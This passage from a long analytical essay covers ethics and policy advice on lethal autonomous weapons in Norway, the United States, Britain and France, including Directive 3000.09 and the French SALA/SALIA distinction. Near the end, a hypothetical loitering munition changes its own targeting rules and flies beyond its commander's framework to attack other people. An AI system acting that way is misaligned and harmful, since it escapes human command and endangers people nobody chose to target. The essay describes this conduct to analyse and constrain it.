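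Unlike most of the legal objections, the dignity argument protects soldiers who are still fighting as well as civilians. It also covers fewer weapons, since it does not apply to a Phalanx gun firing at a missile and applies little to a Harpy attacking an unmanned radar. It leads naturally to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC also wants. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls the danger "digital dehumanization" and asks for a treaty that would prohibit these weapons and any others that inherently operate without meaningful human control.

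The Dutch councils would reject the fourth step because, in their view, the commander made the judgement before launch. But the commander judged a category of people in an area and may never have seen any of them. Whether that judgement is enough depends on how literally one reads "this person" in the first step.

### The Martens clause

Dignity is a moral idea, and those who want it to have legal force often turn to the Martens clause. The clause provides that where no treaty covers a case, established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions repeats it. The Italian committees invoke the clause to support the minimum values that armed forces must respect even in extreme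 violence.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On a cautious reading, it means only that something is not automatically legal because no treaty forbids it. On a more ambitious reading, a weapon is illegal if it offends the public conscience. The International Court of Justice cited the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not conclude that every use of them would be illegal. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle whether autonomous drones that target soldiers are legal.

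Determining what the public conscience dictates is also difficult. Opinion polls are one source, but their results change with the wording of the questions and with the news. Statements by ethics bodies and votes by many governments seem to be better evidence. UNESCO's Recommendation would then be the best evidence available, but its words "as a rule" allow exceptions. The Martens Clause gives states a reason to negotiate a prohibition but does not adequately replace one.

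### Shells and target profiles

The Italian committees mention an obvious objection, that if the purpose is to kill, it makes no difference whether an army uses an ordinary weapon or a robot. Balistreri (2017) defends a similar view in *Robot killer. La rivoluzione robotica nella guerra e le questioni morali*. He thinks critics fear that robots will make us lose our humanity, and he finds the fear unjustified because he sees killer robots as only the latest tools people have made to defeat an enemy.

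An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and a shell cannot recognise anyone as a person. If every killing in war requires a judgement about the individual victim, artillery and most bombs violate dignity too. Few of those who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity want to draw that conclusion.

One reply is that the gun crew chose the place and the moment, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon knows neither exactly. This is true and matters for proportionality and precautions, but it does not support the first step of the argument, because the crew judged a place, not a person.

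It seems better to base the argument on what the machine does than to demand a judgement about every victim. Unlike a shell, an autonomous weapon aimed at people sorts them into those to kill and those to spare, by their shape, their movements or what they are carrying. The European Group holds that dignity limits the conclusions algorithms may draw about persons, and the most serious such conclusion is that someone should die. On this version of the argument, autonomous weapons insult human dignity because they select people to kill without being able to understand what they are selecting.

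The revised argument applies more strongly to some uses of autonomous weapons than to others. Suppose a commander wants to clear a trench that only enemy soldiers occupy. Artillery would kill everyone in it, including anyone about to surrender. An autonomous drone set to attack any human body in the trench for five minutes would do much the same, and it is hard to see why being killed by the drone is more degrading than being killed by artillery. If the commander instead sends the drone into a town to find armed men, it has to distinguish them from everybody else, and the argument applies fully.

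The dignity argument also applies to some attacks that people carry out. The Italian committees refer to "signature strikes", in which forces attack people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. If software finds the pattern and a pilot only confirms it, the victim is selected in nearly the same way as by an autonomous weapon. A pilot at the controls therefore does not by itself satisfy the demand for dignity, and an ethics body that relies on dignity should consider software that recommends targets as well as autonomous weapons.

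### Arkin: machines might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points out that soldiers sometimes kill civilians or prisoners out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and that they shoot too early because they want to survive. He argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was surer of the target. It could also combine data from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each proposed attack against rules derived from the law of war and blocks any attack that would break them.

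Arkin claims that in some kinds of fighting, such robots might break the law less often than soldiers do. If so, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths. He does not claim that the robots would be moral agents or never make mistakes.

The Italian committees doubted the premise, writing that it is easier to program a destructive reaction than a mechanism that inhibits one, and that machines could not yet tell concrete situations apart. That was reasonable in 2017, but machines have since become far better at interpreting images, and this reply weakens as they improve. The rules themselves are still a problem, because a governor can only enforce what someone has expressed as a rule. It could reliably refuse to fire within 200 metres of a listed hospital, but "excessive" civilian harm can't be measured like a distance, and officers disagree about what counts as excessive.

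Heyns agreed with Arkin that robots would not act out of panic or revenge. But he argued that if it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical skill can make it right.

This is consistent, but it may lead to many more civilian deaths. If soldiers in a campaign would unlawfully kill thirty civilians and autonomous weapons only ten, Heyns's principle would still require sending the soldiers. Twenty more civilians, who also have dignity, would die so that a person could make each decision. Someone who thinks that dignity always outweighs the number of deaths can accept this, but should do so openly rather than assume that the machines will turn out to be worse.

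An army may not have to make this choice, because it could fit Arkin's governor to a weapon that a soldier aims and fires. The software could then veto a shot but never choose a target. This would prevent many of the crimes he worries about without giving a machine the decision to kill, and the soldier could still show mercy by declining a lawful shot. The arrangement would be slower and would need a soldier who is present or has a working connection, so it would not satisfy forces that want autonomy to avoid those limits. But it weakens the claim that concern for civilians is a reason to let machines select people as targets.

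Arkin's argument also leaves out responsibility. If using an autonomous weapon results in ten unlawful killings instead of thirty, someone must still answer for those ten, and it is usually clearer who that is when soldiers do the killing. A Norwegian ethics committee based its case mainly on accountability, and its advice could have affected where money went.

### Norway's pension fund

The Government Pension Fund Global invests Norway's oil revenue, and in 2020 it held shares in more than 9,000 companies. The Council on Ethics applies two kinds of rule from the fund's ethical guidelines when it advises the central bank. Product criteria exclude companies for making certain products, such as tobacco or cluster munitions, regardless of how buyers use them. Conduct criteria apply when there is an unacceptable risk that a company contributes to serious wrongs, including violations of people's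 rights in war.

In April 2019 the government appointed a committee under Professor Ola Mestad to review the guidelines. The committee reported in June 2020, and its English summary is the Norwegian government's *Values and Responsibility* (2020). The committee proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list of weapons that "through their normal use violate fundamental humanitarian principles". These weapons would have joined biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and a few others. The Council on Ethics (2021) put the new category first in its summary of the proposed changes to the product criteria.

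Norway's committee argued that once automation amounts to autonomy, people hand over the decision to use force as well as its execution. The system then selects, to varying degrees, when, how and against whom to use lethal force. The committee thought this fundamentally problematic without meaningful human control. It accepted that machines might one day distinguish civilians from military targets as the law requires, which is much of what Arkin hopes for. Even then, it would object and exclude the companies because of the "erosion and disintegration of accountability" that would follow.

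The committee wanted the criterion to cover the development and production of both finished weapons and their key components. The fund might therefore have divested from a company that supplied only target-selection software, even before any army had used the weapon. The proposed guidelines did not define autonomous weapons, so the Council on Ethics would have had to decide whether systems such as the Harpy or the Phalanx counted.

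The government announced its decision on 9 April 2021. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021), the government agreed that these weapons had fundamentally problematic aspects but declined to propose a criterion "at this time", because there was no clear definition of lethal autonomous weapons and, according to the committee, nobody had yet used them. The ministry promised to keep examining the idea in light of international talks.

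These reasons do not fit together well. Without a definition, one cannot know whether anybody has used the weapons, and on the broad definition armies had been using them for decades. The second reason is also weak for an investor, because a criterion that covers development is most useful before the weapons are in service, while a company can still decide not to make them. The lack of a definition is the better reason, because exclusion is public and can badly damage a company, so the Council on Ethics must be able to justify it. But the ministry could have written a narrow definition for the fund's own use, since, as the committee had pointed out, some of the fund's criteria, such as the one on severe environmental damage, do not rest on any treaty.

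The government found other changes in the same package easier. It extended the rule on nuclear weapons to platforms, such as submarines, that can carry only those weapons. It also added a criterion against producers of recreational cannabis, which was not in the committee's draft guidelines. Norway prohibits cannabis and has ratified the international drug conventions, so the government could rely on existing law. For autonomous weapons, it chose to wait for the Geneva talks, in which any state can block an agreement.

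The government accepted the committee's proposal for a new conduct criterion on selling weapons to states that use them in serious and systematic violation of the law of war. A company that sold autonomous weapons to such a state could therefore still lose the fund's investment, but because of the buyer's conduct rather than the weapon's autonomy.

The debate about the fund has since moved in the opposite direction. Investor.bg's *Норвегия може би скоро ще позволи на държавния си фонд да инвестира*, citing Reuters, reports that parliament voted on 4 November 2025 to review the guidelines. The main issue was nuclear weapons. The fund could not invest in fourteen defence companies, including Lockheed Martin, Boeing and BAE Systems, because they make components for these weapons, yet Norway buys fighter aircraft and frigates from some of them. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister and former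 head of NATO, said it was inconsistent to pay these companies large sums for weapons but consider it unethical to earn much smaller sums from their shares. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left party, answered that buying equipment the country needs is very different from investing in nuclear weapons.

Norway's Ministry of Finance appointed a new committee. According to the Norwegian government's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, the committee's mandate stresses that Norway faces its most serious security situation since the Second World War. The ministry's *Ethical guidelines* explains that interim guidelines apply during the review.

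The committee, led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, delivered its report on 15 October 2026. The only detailed account available here is an article from the business news site Blueconomy, *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari degli alleati*, which should be read with some caution.

 

Blueconomy reports that the committee would keep the ban on nuclear weapons but exempt companies based in allied states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The Council on Ethics would lose its power to recommend exclusions directly. The committee would also drop the criterion on weapons that buyers use in violation of humanitarian law, which would remove the indirect way to exclude a maker of autonomous weapons. The Norwegian Red Cross and several left-wing parties criticised the report, and centre-right parties welcomed it.

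Stoltenberg's point about consistency would also apply to autonomous weapons. If the Norwegian armed forces bought them, a minister could ask why the fund should refuse to own shares in the supplier. The government plans to present its proposal in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote on it around mid-year.

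## The United States and Britain from 2019: advice inside defence ministries

The Italian committees and the European Group could argue from principle because nobody expected them to write rules for an army. The American and British defence ministries needed such rules and chose their own advisers to help. Both ministries now require human involvement in the use of autonomous weapons, but neither has set a minimum level.

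### The Defense Innovation Board's five principles

The Defense Innovation Board advises the US secretary of defense on technology. Its members were technology executives and academics appointed by the department, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. In 2018 the department asked the board for ethical principles to cover all its uses of artificial intelligence. Google had just decided not to renew a contract for software that analysed drone footage, after protests by its employees. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the board.

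The board issued its non-binding recommendations on 31 October 2019, after fifteen months of private deliberation and public meetings (Klare 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). In February 2020 the department adopted all five recommended principles for both combat and non-combat uses, but reworded them.

| Principle | The board, 2019 | The department, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use and outcomes | Adds "care" to judgment and leaves out outcomes |
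| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the systems and can audit them | "Relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | A well-defined domain of use, with testing throughout a system's life | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout a system's life |
| Governable | Systems avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic mechanisms can shut down those that escalate or misbehave | Systems avoid unintended consequences, and it is possible to shut down those that misbehave |

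The department also replaced "should" with "will", which makes its version firmer, but dropping "outcomes" weakens it. If a drone attacks a column of refugees although its designers, testers and commander all did their work properly, the board's wording still makes people responsible for the result. Under the department's wording, they are responsible for developing, deploying and using the drone, and each can reply that they did so correctly. The Dutch councils conceded in 2021 that this kind of harm was quite possible.

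The board explicitly allowed automatic shutdown under the principle of governability, and the department did not specify who or what must shut a system down. A loitering munition that deactivates itself when it malfunctions could therefore meet the principle even if nobody can send it commands after launch.

The five principles in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* apply to payroll software as well as to missiles, so they could hardly settle who must approve an attack. The document built on the Defense Department's existing policies, and the main one for weapons was Directive 3000.09.

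### Directive 3000.09, step by step

The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and published a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Paul Scharre had led the group that drafted the original, and he annotated the new text in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Michael Horowitz presented the revision to reporters as director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office. The Dutch councils had taken their three conditions for meaningful human control from Scharre and Horowitz, so the directive and the Dutch advice have much in common.

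The central rule is that each weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the kind of fighting, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. They also distinguish judgment from control. A commander who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon exercises judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own targets. This idea is close to the Dutch councils' "wider loop".

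An army project for a loitering munition that finds and attacks tanks by itself would go through the following steps:

1. Officials classify the weapon. It counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, because no operator chooses the tanks.
2. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the project. They examine the design, the safety measures, the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
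3. Engineers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The munition must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask for new instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls.
4. Before the army fields the weapon, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They want to see test results, training, procedures and a full legal review.
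5. Anyone who authorises or operates the munition must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The third step sets the most concrete limit, since a munition that searches for longer than its commander intended has failed. But the commander chooses how long and where it searches. The directive would allow a search of ten minutes over a desert or ten hours near a town, if senior officials considered it appropriate and lawyers considered it lawful.

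The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review if they have no autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people, as a Phalanx gun does when it fires at missiles. Supervised defences for deployed uncrewed vehicles are exempt on the same condition. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against objects are also exempt. An autonomous weapon that targets people must go through the review, but the directive does not prohibit it.

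The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the directive still excludes cyber weapons, for which the department has other policies. The directive also excludes mines, although they meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

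Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review in the directive's first seven years. When asked in 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. A spokesperson gave a similar answer later that year, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The silence could mean that the review is so demanding that nobody applied, or that officials categorised weapons in ways that exempted them from review.

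The 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions and a working group to support the reviewers, but no major new limits. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it turned a vague process into one that officials could follow. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, which the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic wrote with Human Rights Watch, described this as part of the danger, because the directive could make such weapons easier to develop. Both are probably right, since a clear route to approval makes it more likely that reviews take place and that projects pass them.

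### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one available, though the department may have finished a revision without releasing it.

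The memorandum calls for AI that is "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action, but it does not set any level of human judgment. Taken literally, that definition would be hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can watch or stop after launch. But Trump also wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the department could regard some of the directive's reviews that way. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days left enough time to study the risk of friendly fire, including cases in which an enemy manipulates a hastily fielded system to cause it.

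The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, without publishing it. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well be current practice, but the directive does not require it, so the department could change it without breaking its own policy.

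Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. When a commander launches more of these systems at once, people have less time to judge each attack.

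### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, refused and asked for a contract that ruled out using its models for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to protect against foreign sabotage, and Anthropic sued. By October it was asking the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates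 for unbiased LLM rules*.

The government has a serious argument on its side. Voters cannot remove a company's managers, who know little about most military operations and might withdraw a system that soldiers depend on. Trump's June memorandum therefore orders agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

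Still, the dispute exposed a gap in official policy. The directive requires reviews but does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and no treaty bans them as a class, so "any lawful use" can include them. The only explicit prohibition at issue was the one Anthropic had asked for. If the directive had contained such a ban, Anthropic's condition on weapons would only have repeated it, and the Pentagon would have had little to object to except that a supplier had asked for it.

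Even that prohibition might have been unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. The directive defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not "fully" autonomous ones, so both sides could have signed the same clause and disagreed about what it forbade. A language model may also contribute to an attack without being part of a weapon, for example by recommending targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

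### Britain: involvement that depends on context

The British Ministry of Defence set up an AI ethics advisory panel in 2021. One of the ministry's most senior civil servants chaired it, and its members included academics, people from industry and critics of autonomous weapons. The panel advised on *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the ministry's June 2022 policy on military AI, but had no power to approve or block it.

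The policy has five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They resemble the American ones, but the British text is stronger on responsibility. It requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. It also requires accountability for the outcomes of AI systems, the point the Pentagon had dropped.

The ministry opposes any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The ministry's policy could still allow a weapon to attack without live supervision, because for some systems it may be enough that people set the operating limits beforehand. Article 36 had objected to this reasoning in 2013, arguing that people set some limits for every machine.

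In November 2024 the ministry turned its principles into internal rules with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive for everyone in the ministry and the armed forces who develops or uses AI. The main defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks, keep testing a system throughout its life and refer serious risks to more senior people. But JSP 936 does not specify how much an operator must know, how long a weapon may search or which targets it may never attack.

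A House of Lords committee had meanwhile examined British policy in public. Its report *Proceed with Caution*, published in December 2023, found that the government had not met its aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible. The committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It also wanted the ethics panel to have a wider remit and work more openly.

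The government replied in February 2024. It agreed that caution was necessary but refused to adopt a definition. It argued that others would use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems, and that this would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. The definition is therefore missing at least partly because the government did not want the treaty that might follow.

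The same government has committed to keeping human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI, so it evidently does not object to firm rules as such. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for many more uncrewed systems and a digital network connecting sensors and weapons by 2027. The 2022 standard still appears to be British policy in late 2026.

### Why neither government sets a minimum

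Both governments can point out that a person may control a weapon badly. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had very little time, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. The crew's decision would have satisfied a rule that a human must approve each attack, but a machine with a better sensor and no human operator might not have fired.

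Approval may also take too long. A warship facing several missiles at once may have only seconds to shoot them down, so having to approve each shot could get the crew killed. The American exemptions for ships and bases exist for this reason.

These are good arguments against requiring approval for every attack, but they do not show that there should be no minimum. Critics answer that nobody can breach a standard that sets no minimum conditions. Whatever a commander did, the ministry can say afterwards that the level of judgment was appropriate or that the involvement suited the context, and an outsider cannot name a condition the commander failed to meet.

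Minimum conditions need not include human approval of each attack. A government could forbid autonomous weapons that target people and require limits on area and time for all others, as the ICRC proposes. A Phalanx gun at sea would meet these conditions. The Tornado case also supports such conditions, because the Patriot crew approved the attack without knowing what they were attacking. Article 36's demand for adequate information directly addresses that failure.

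The critics' answer fully applies only to the level of human involvement. An American programme office that fields an autonomous weapon without the required review or a waiver breaks the directive, and the law of war applies in any case. But procedures depend on the people who carry them out, and an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found weaknesses there. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the auditors' survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these tenets had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small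 sample, and some were at an early stage. The tenets were also only guidance in a memo, so these officials had not broken a rule.

Ministries also argue that fixed limits go out of date and that an enemy can exploit them. If a drone always stops searching after ten minutes, a tank crew will hide for longer than that. Keeping the exact figure secret would solve much of this problem, and the yearly review that Trump has ordered would let the Pentagon adjust the figure.

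### Whether the advisers could object

The Pentagon chose the members of the Defense Innovation Board and could remove them. In early 2021 a new defense secretary dismissed the members of most of the department's advisory boards, including this one. But the board worked fairly openly. It held public meetings and published its recommendations under its own name, so anyone can see that the department later dropped the word "outcomes".

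The British panel had less independence. The ministry picked its members, and a ministry official ran the meetings. The main public result was a policy that the ministry wrote and issued itself. Members could object in meetings, but the panel did not publish its own opinion, so readers cannot tell which passages the members opposed or what advice the ministry rejected.

A public council can do more than advisers inside a ministry, since it can take up a subject without being asked. Members of the German Ethics Council who disagree with its opinions can publish their dissent alongside them. The Dutch councils received a written answer from the cabinet. In Britain, the Lords committee came closest to this role because it took evidence in public and received a written reply.

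The advisers inside the ministries had more influence, though. The Pentagon adopted all five of the board's principles within four months, while the British government rejected the Lords committee's request for a definition.

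## France, 2021: autonomy under a chain of command

France also has a military ethics committee inside its defence ministry, but unlike the British panel, it publishes its own opinions. In April 2021 the committee advised the government to reject lethal weapons that can change their own rules and to accept, under certain conditions, weapons that choose targets within limits a commander has set. French policy still follows this distinction.

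### A committee for the minister

Florence Parly, the armed forces minister, launched the Defence Ethics Committee on 10 January 2020. She had appointed its 18 members the month before. Bernard Pêcheur, a former section president of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, chaired it, with a former chief of defence staff as his deputy. The other members included serving officers, procurement officials, a neurologist, a historian, an aerospace researcher and the president of a cooperative bank. Members serve three-year terms and can serve a second.

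The committee only advises, but it can take up subjects on its own initiative. The chief of defence staff and the heads of procurement and administration can also put questions to it. In her launch speech, *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense* (Parly, 2020), the minister told the members she expected real freedom of tone and thought.

While asking for advice on autonomous weapons, she declared that France would never entrust a life-or-death decision to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. She also expected armies everywhere to use autonomous weapons much more, and wanted well-considered replies to criticism of military AI. Her declaration answered part of her question, but the committee could still decide where "fully autonomous" begins, and most of the opinion's practical effect depends on that.

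### SALA and SALIA

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) begins with a complaint about the word "autonomous". The European Group had made the same complaint. People write a weapon's software, the committee points out, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". It therefore uses "autonomous" only as roboticists do, for a machine that computes and performs non-trivial actions in a changing environment without help from a person or another device. It then sorts weapons into three classes:

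- An automated weapon has a simple mechanism that reacts to an object, such as a naval mine that detects a warship. Weapons that automate only minor functions, such as holding altitude, also belong here.
- A SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, a lethal weapon with some autonomy) can identify, classify, intercept and engage targets. A commander assigns it these tasks after assessing the situation, within limits of space and time. It must have safeguards against failure and misuse, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting to their superiors.
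- A SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*) can change its own rules of operation, above all those on engaging targets, beyond the framework set for its use. It can compute decisions and act on them without any assessment of the situation by a human commander.

The committee could have used a broader definition of a SALA. A July 2020 report by Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. Most SALIA would have been SALA under that definition. The committee quoted it but preferred one close to the position French diplomats were already defending in Geneva.

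### Why the committee refuses SALA

The committee's main argument is that a weapon that gives itself a new mission does something nobody in the chain of command has ordered. Orders pass from the president and the government through commanders to the soldier who fires, and reports come back the same way. The committee also considers it unconstitutional for a weapon to give itself a new mission. France's constitution makes the president head of the armed forces and puts them at the government's disposal, which implies the principle that the state must be free to decide how it uses them. A weapon that crossed a border to attack a target of its own choosing would take that decision away from elected leaders.

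The legal argument is that nobody could be sure a SALA would obey the law of war. The committee gives the example of a soldier who faces an armed person with an adult's build but a child's features. Soldiers do not always resolve this dilemma the same way, because the right decision depends on context, the rules of engagement and many faint signals. The example counts equally against a SALIA that a commander has sent to find armed people, because the difficulty comes from judging people by sensor, whether or not the weapon can change its rules.

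The committee also argues that SALA would violate the honour, dignity and humanity to which French soldiers commit themselves. It mainly means the soldiers' own dignity, whereas Heyns and the other critics had meant the dignity of the people the weapons might kill. It fears an "identity crisis" in the forces if machines open fire for them, and a loss of public support.

Gouttefarde and de Ganay had added that fully autonomous weapons were of no operational interest to the forces. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a committee member who directed the ministry's strategic research institute, agrees. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, he calls such weapons "militarily useless" because nobody could predict what they would do. Yet the committee thinks an enemy state or terrorist group will probably use them. Both claims can be true, since a group that does not care whom it kills needs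 predictability less. The claim of uselessness is harder to reconcile with the committee's remark that, in exceptional cases, overriding a weapon's specifications might bring an advantage that commanders would find acceptable.

### The five Cs

The committee thinks SALIA could react to hypersonic missiles and drone swarms faster than people can, strike more precisely, watch large areas for longer and keep soldiers away from roadside bombs. But it sets five conditions, the "five Cs": command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. Many of its 25 guidelines do not specify who must carry them out, but they imply different duties for designers, commanders and operators.

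| Condition | Designer | Commander | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Prevent the weapon from leaving its mission framework by itself, or from giving another weapon a task outside that weapon's framework | Set the target, area, time limit, constraints and rules of engagement for each mission; approve any change; assess the consequences of every lethal action | Use the weapon only within the framework, and alert superiors when an urgent situation no longer fits it |
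| Risk control | Analyse ethical risks from the first specification, and test the weapon before it enters service and throughout its life | Keep doctrine up to date as the weapon changes | Report errors and experience from operations |
| Compliance | Supply what lawyers need for a review, and ask for a new one when an update changes what the weapon does | Use the weapon only in ways the law allows | Follow the law of war and refuse unlawful orders |
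| Competence | Show people what the weapon is doing and what it will try to do next, and give them means to take over | Learn the weapon's limits and have everyone trained before using it | Question the weapon's suggestions, and keep the skill to intervene |
| Confidence | Have each critical function qualified, so that investigators can examine it after an accident, and keep the key technology under national control | Keep to the uses for which the weapon has qualified; a new use needs a formal process | Know who is responsible for what under the written chain of responsibility |

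The duty to set a framework for each mission is the firmest of these. Even in an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly approve a new framework before a SALIA may follow it. The committee also says that only the chain of command may change targets or cancel a mission in progress. Read literally, that would bar a munition from calling off its own attack when it recognises a hospital. A commander can avoid this by writing the exception into the original framework, and the committee's checklist for legal reviews includes the question of what a weapon should do when collateral damage is uncertain.

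The committee is less strict about stopping a weapon. It wants emergency deactivation "if necessary" and lists possible means, such as a command to abort, self-destruction after a loss of contact, or orders confirmed through two separate channels. But it calls a device that disables the weapon "merely one solution". The committee also reprints definitions from the forces' joint doctrine centre, which allow a "semi-autonomous" weapon to break off communication deliberately, for example to stay hidden. If contact fails unintentionally, the weapon must keep strictly to the last framework it received, which may include instructions to return or wait.

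The committee rejects using people as a last resort when a machine's automatic functions "don't know what to do". An operator who has watched a screen passively for three hours and suddenly has to take over is unlikely to understand the situation. The duty to keep operators informed throughout the mission is meant to prevent this.

### One valley, two munitions

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack enemy mortar crews in a valley. The framework covers four square kilometres and thirty minutes, and permits attacks only on people operating a mortar. The munition detects three groups of people, matches one to its target profile and attacks that group. It is a SALIA because it operated within the limits of the framework.

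A second munition with the same orders finds no mortar. During the flight, its software has registered that men unloading crates often appear near mortar positions. It adds them to its targets, flies over the ridge into the next valley and attacks men unloading crates there. It has changed both its rules of engagement and its mission, which makes it a SALA.

The first munition still selects whom to kill, because the commander chose only a category of people and a place, and the munition picked these men out of the three groups. If it had misidentified farmers carrying an irrigation pipe as a mortar crew, it would have killed them while staying within its framework. Both munitions are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition, and the committee concedes in an appendix that the ICRC classes as "autonomous" some weapons that French doctrine calls "semi-autonomous".

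Laurent Gisel, an ICRC expert interviewed in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), objects to both kinds of weapon when they target people. He adds that a fighter may surrender or be wounded between activation and strike. If the mortar crew had raised their hands ten minutes after launch, the commander's rules would have protected them only if the software could recognise the gesture.

If the committee replied that software decides nothing because people wrote its rules, it would excuse SALA as well, since people also wrote the software that allowed the second munition to add new targets. SALA and SALIA differ in what the commander could know beforehand. The commander could foresee an attack on someone near a mortar in this valley and judge whether to accept the risk of error, but could not have foreseen the attack in the next valley. The boundary between SALA and SALIA therefore protects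 command, and protects the people in the first valley only indirectly, by making the commander responsible for choosing rules and limits that are safe enough, much as in the Dutch councils' wider loop.

The boundary is also less clear than in the example of the two munitions. The committee accepts that a SALIA may contain learning software that can change its own rules during a mission, as long as the chain of command prevails. It prefers machine learning to take place between missions, but asks only that the conditions for learning during a mission be clearly specified. If the first munition refined how it recognizes a mortar while in flight, it might attack people it would not have attacked at launch, without leaving the valley. The committee gives no test for deciding whether this is a new rule or a better application of the old one.

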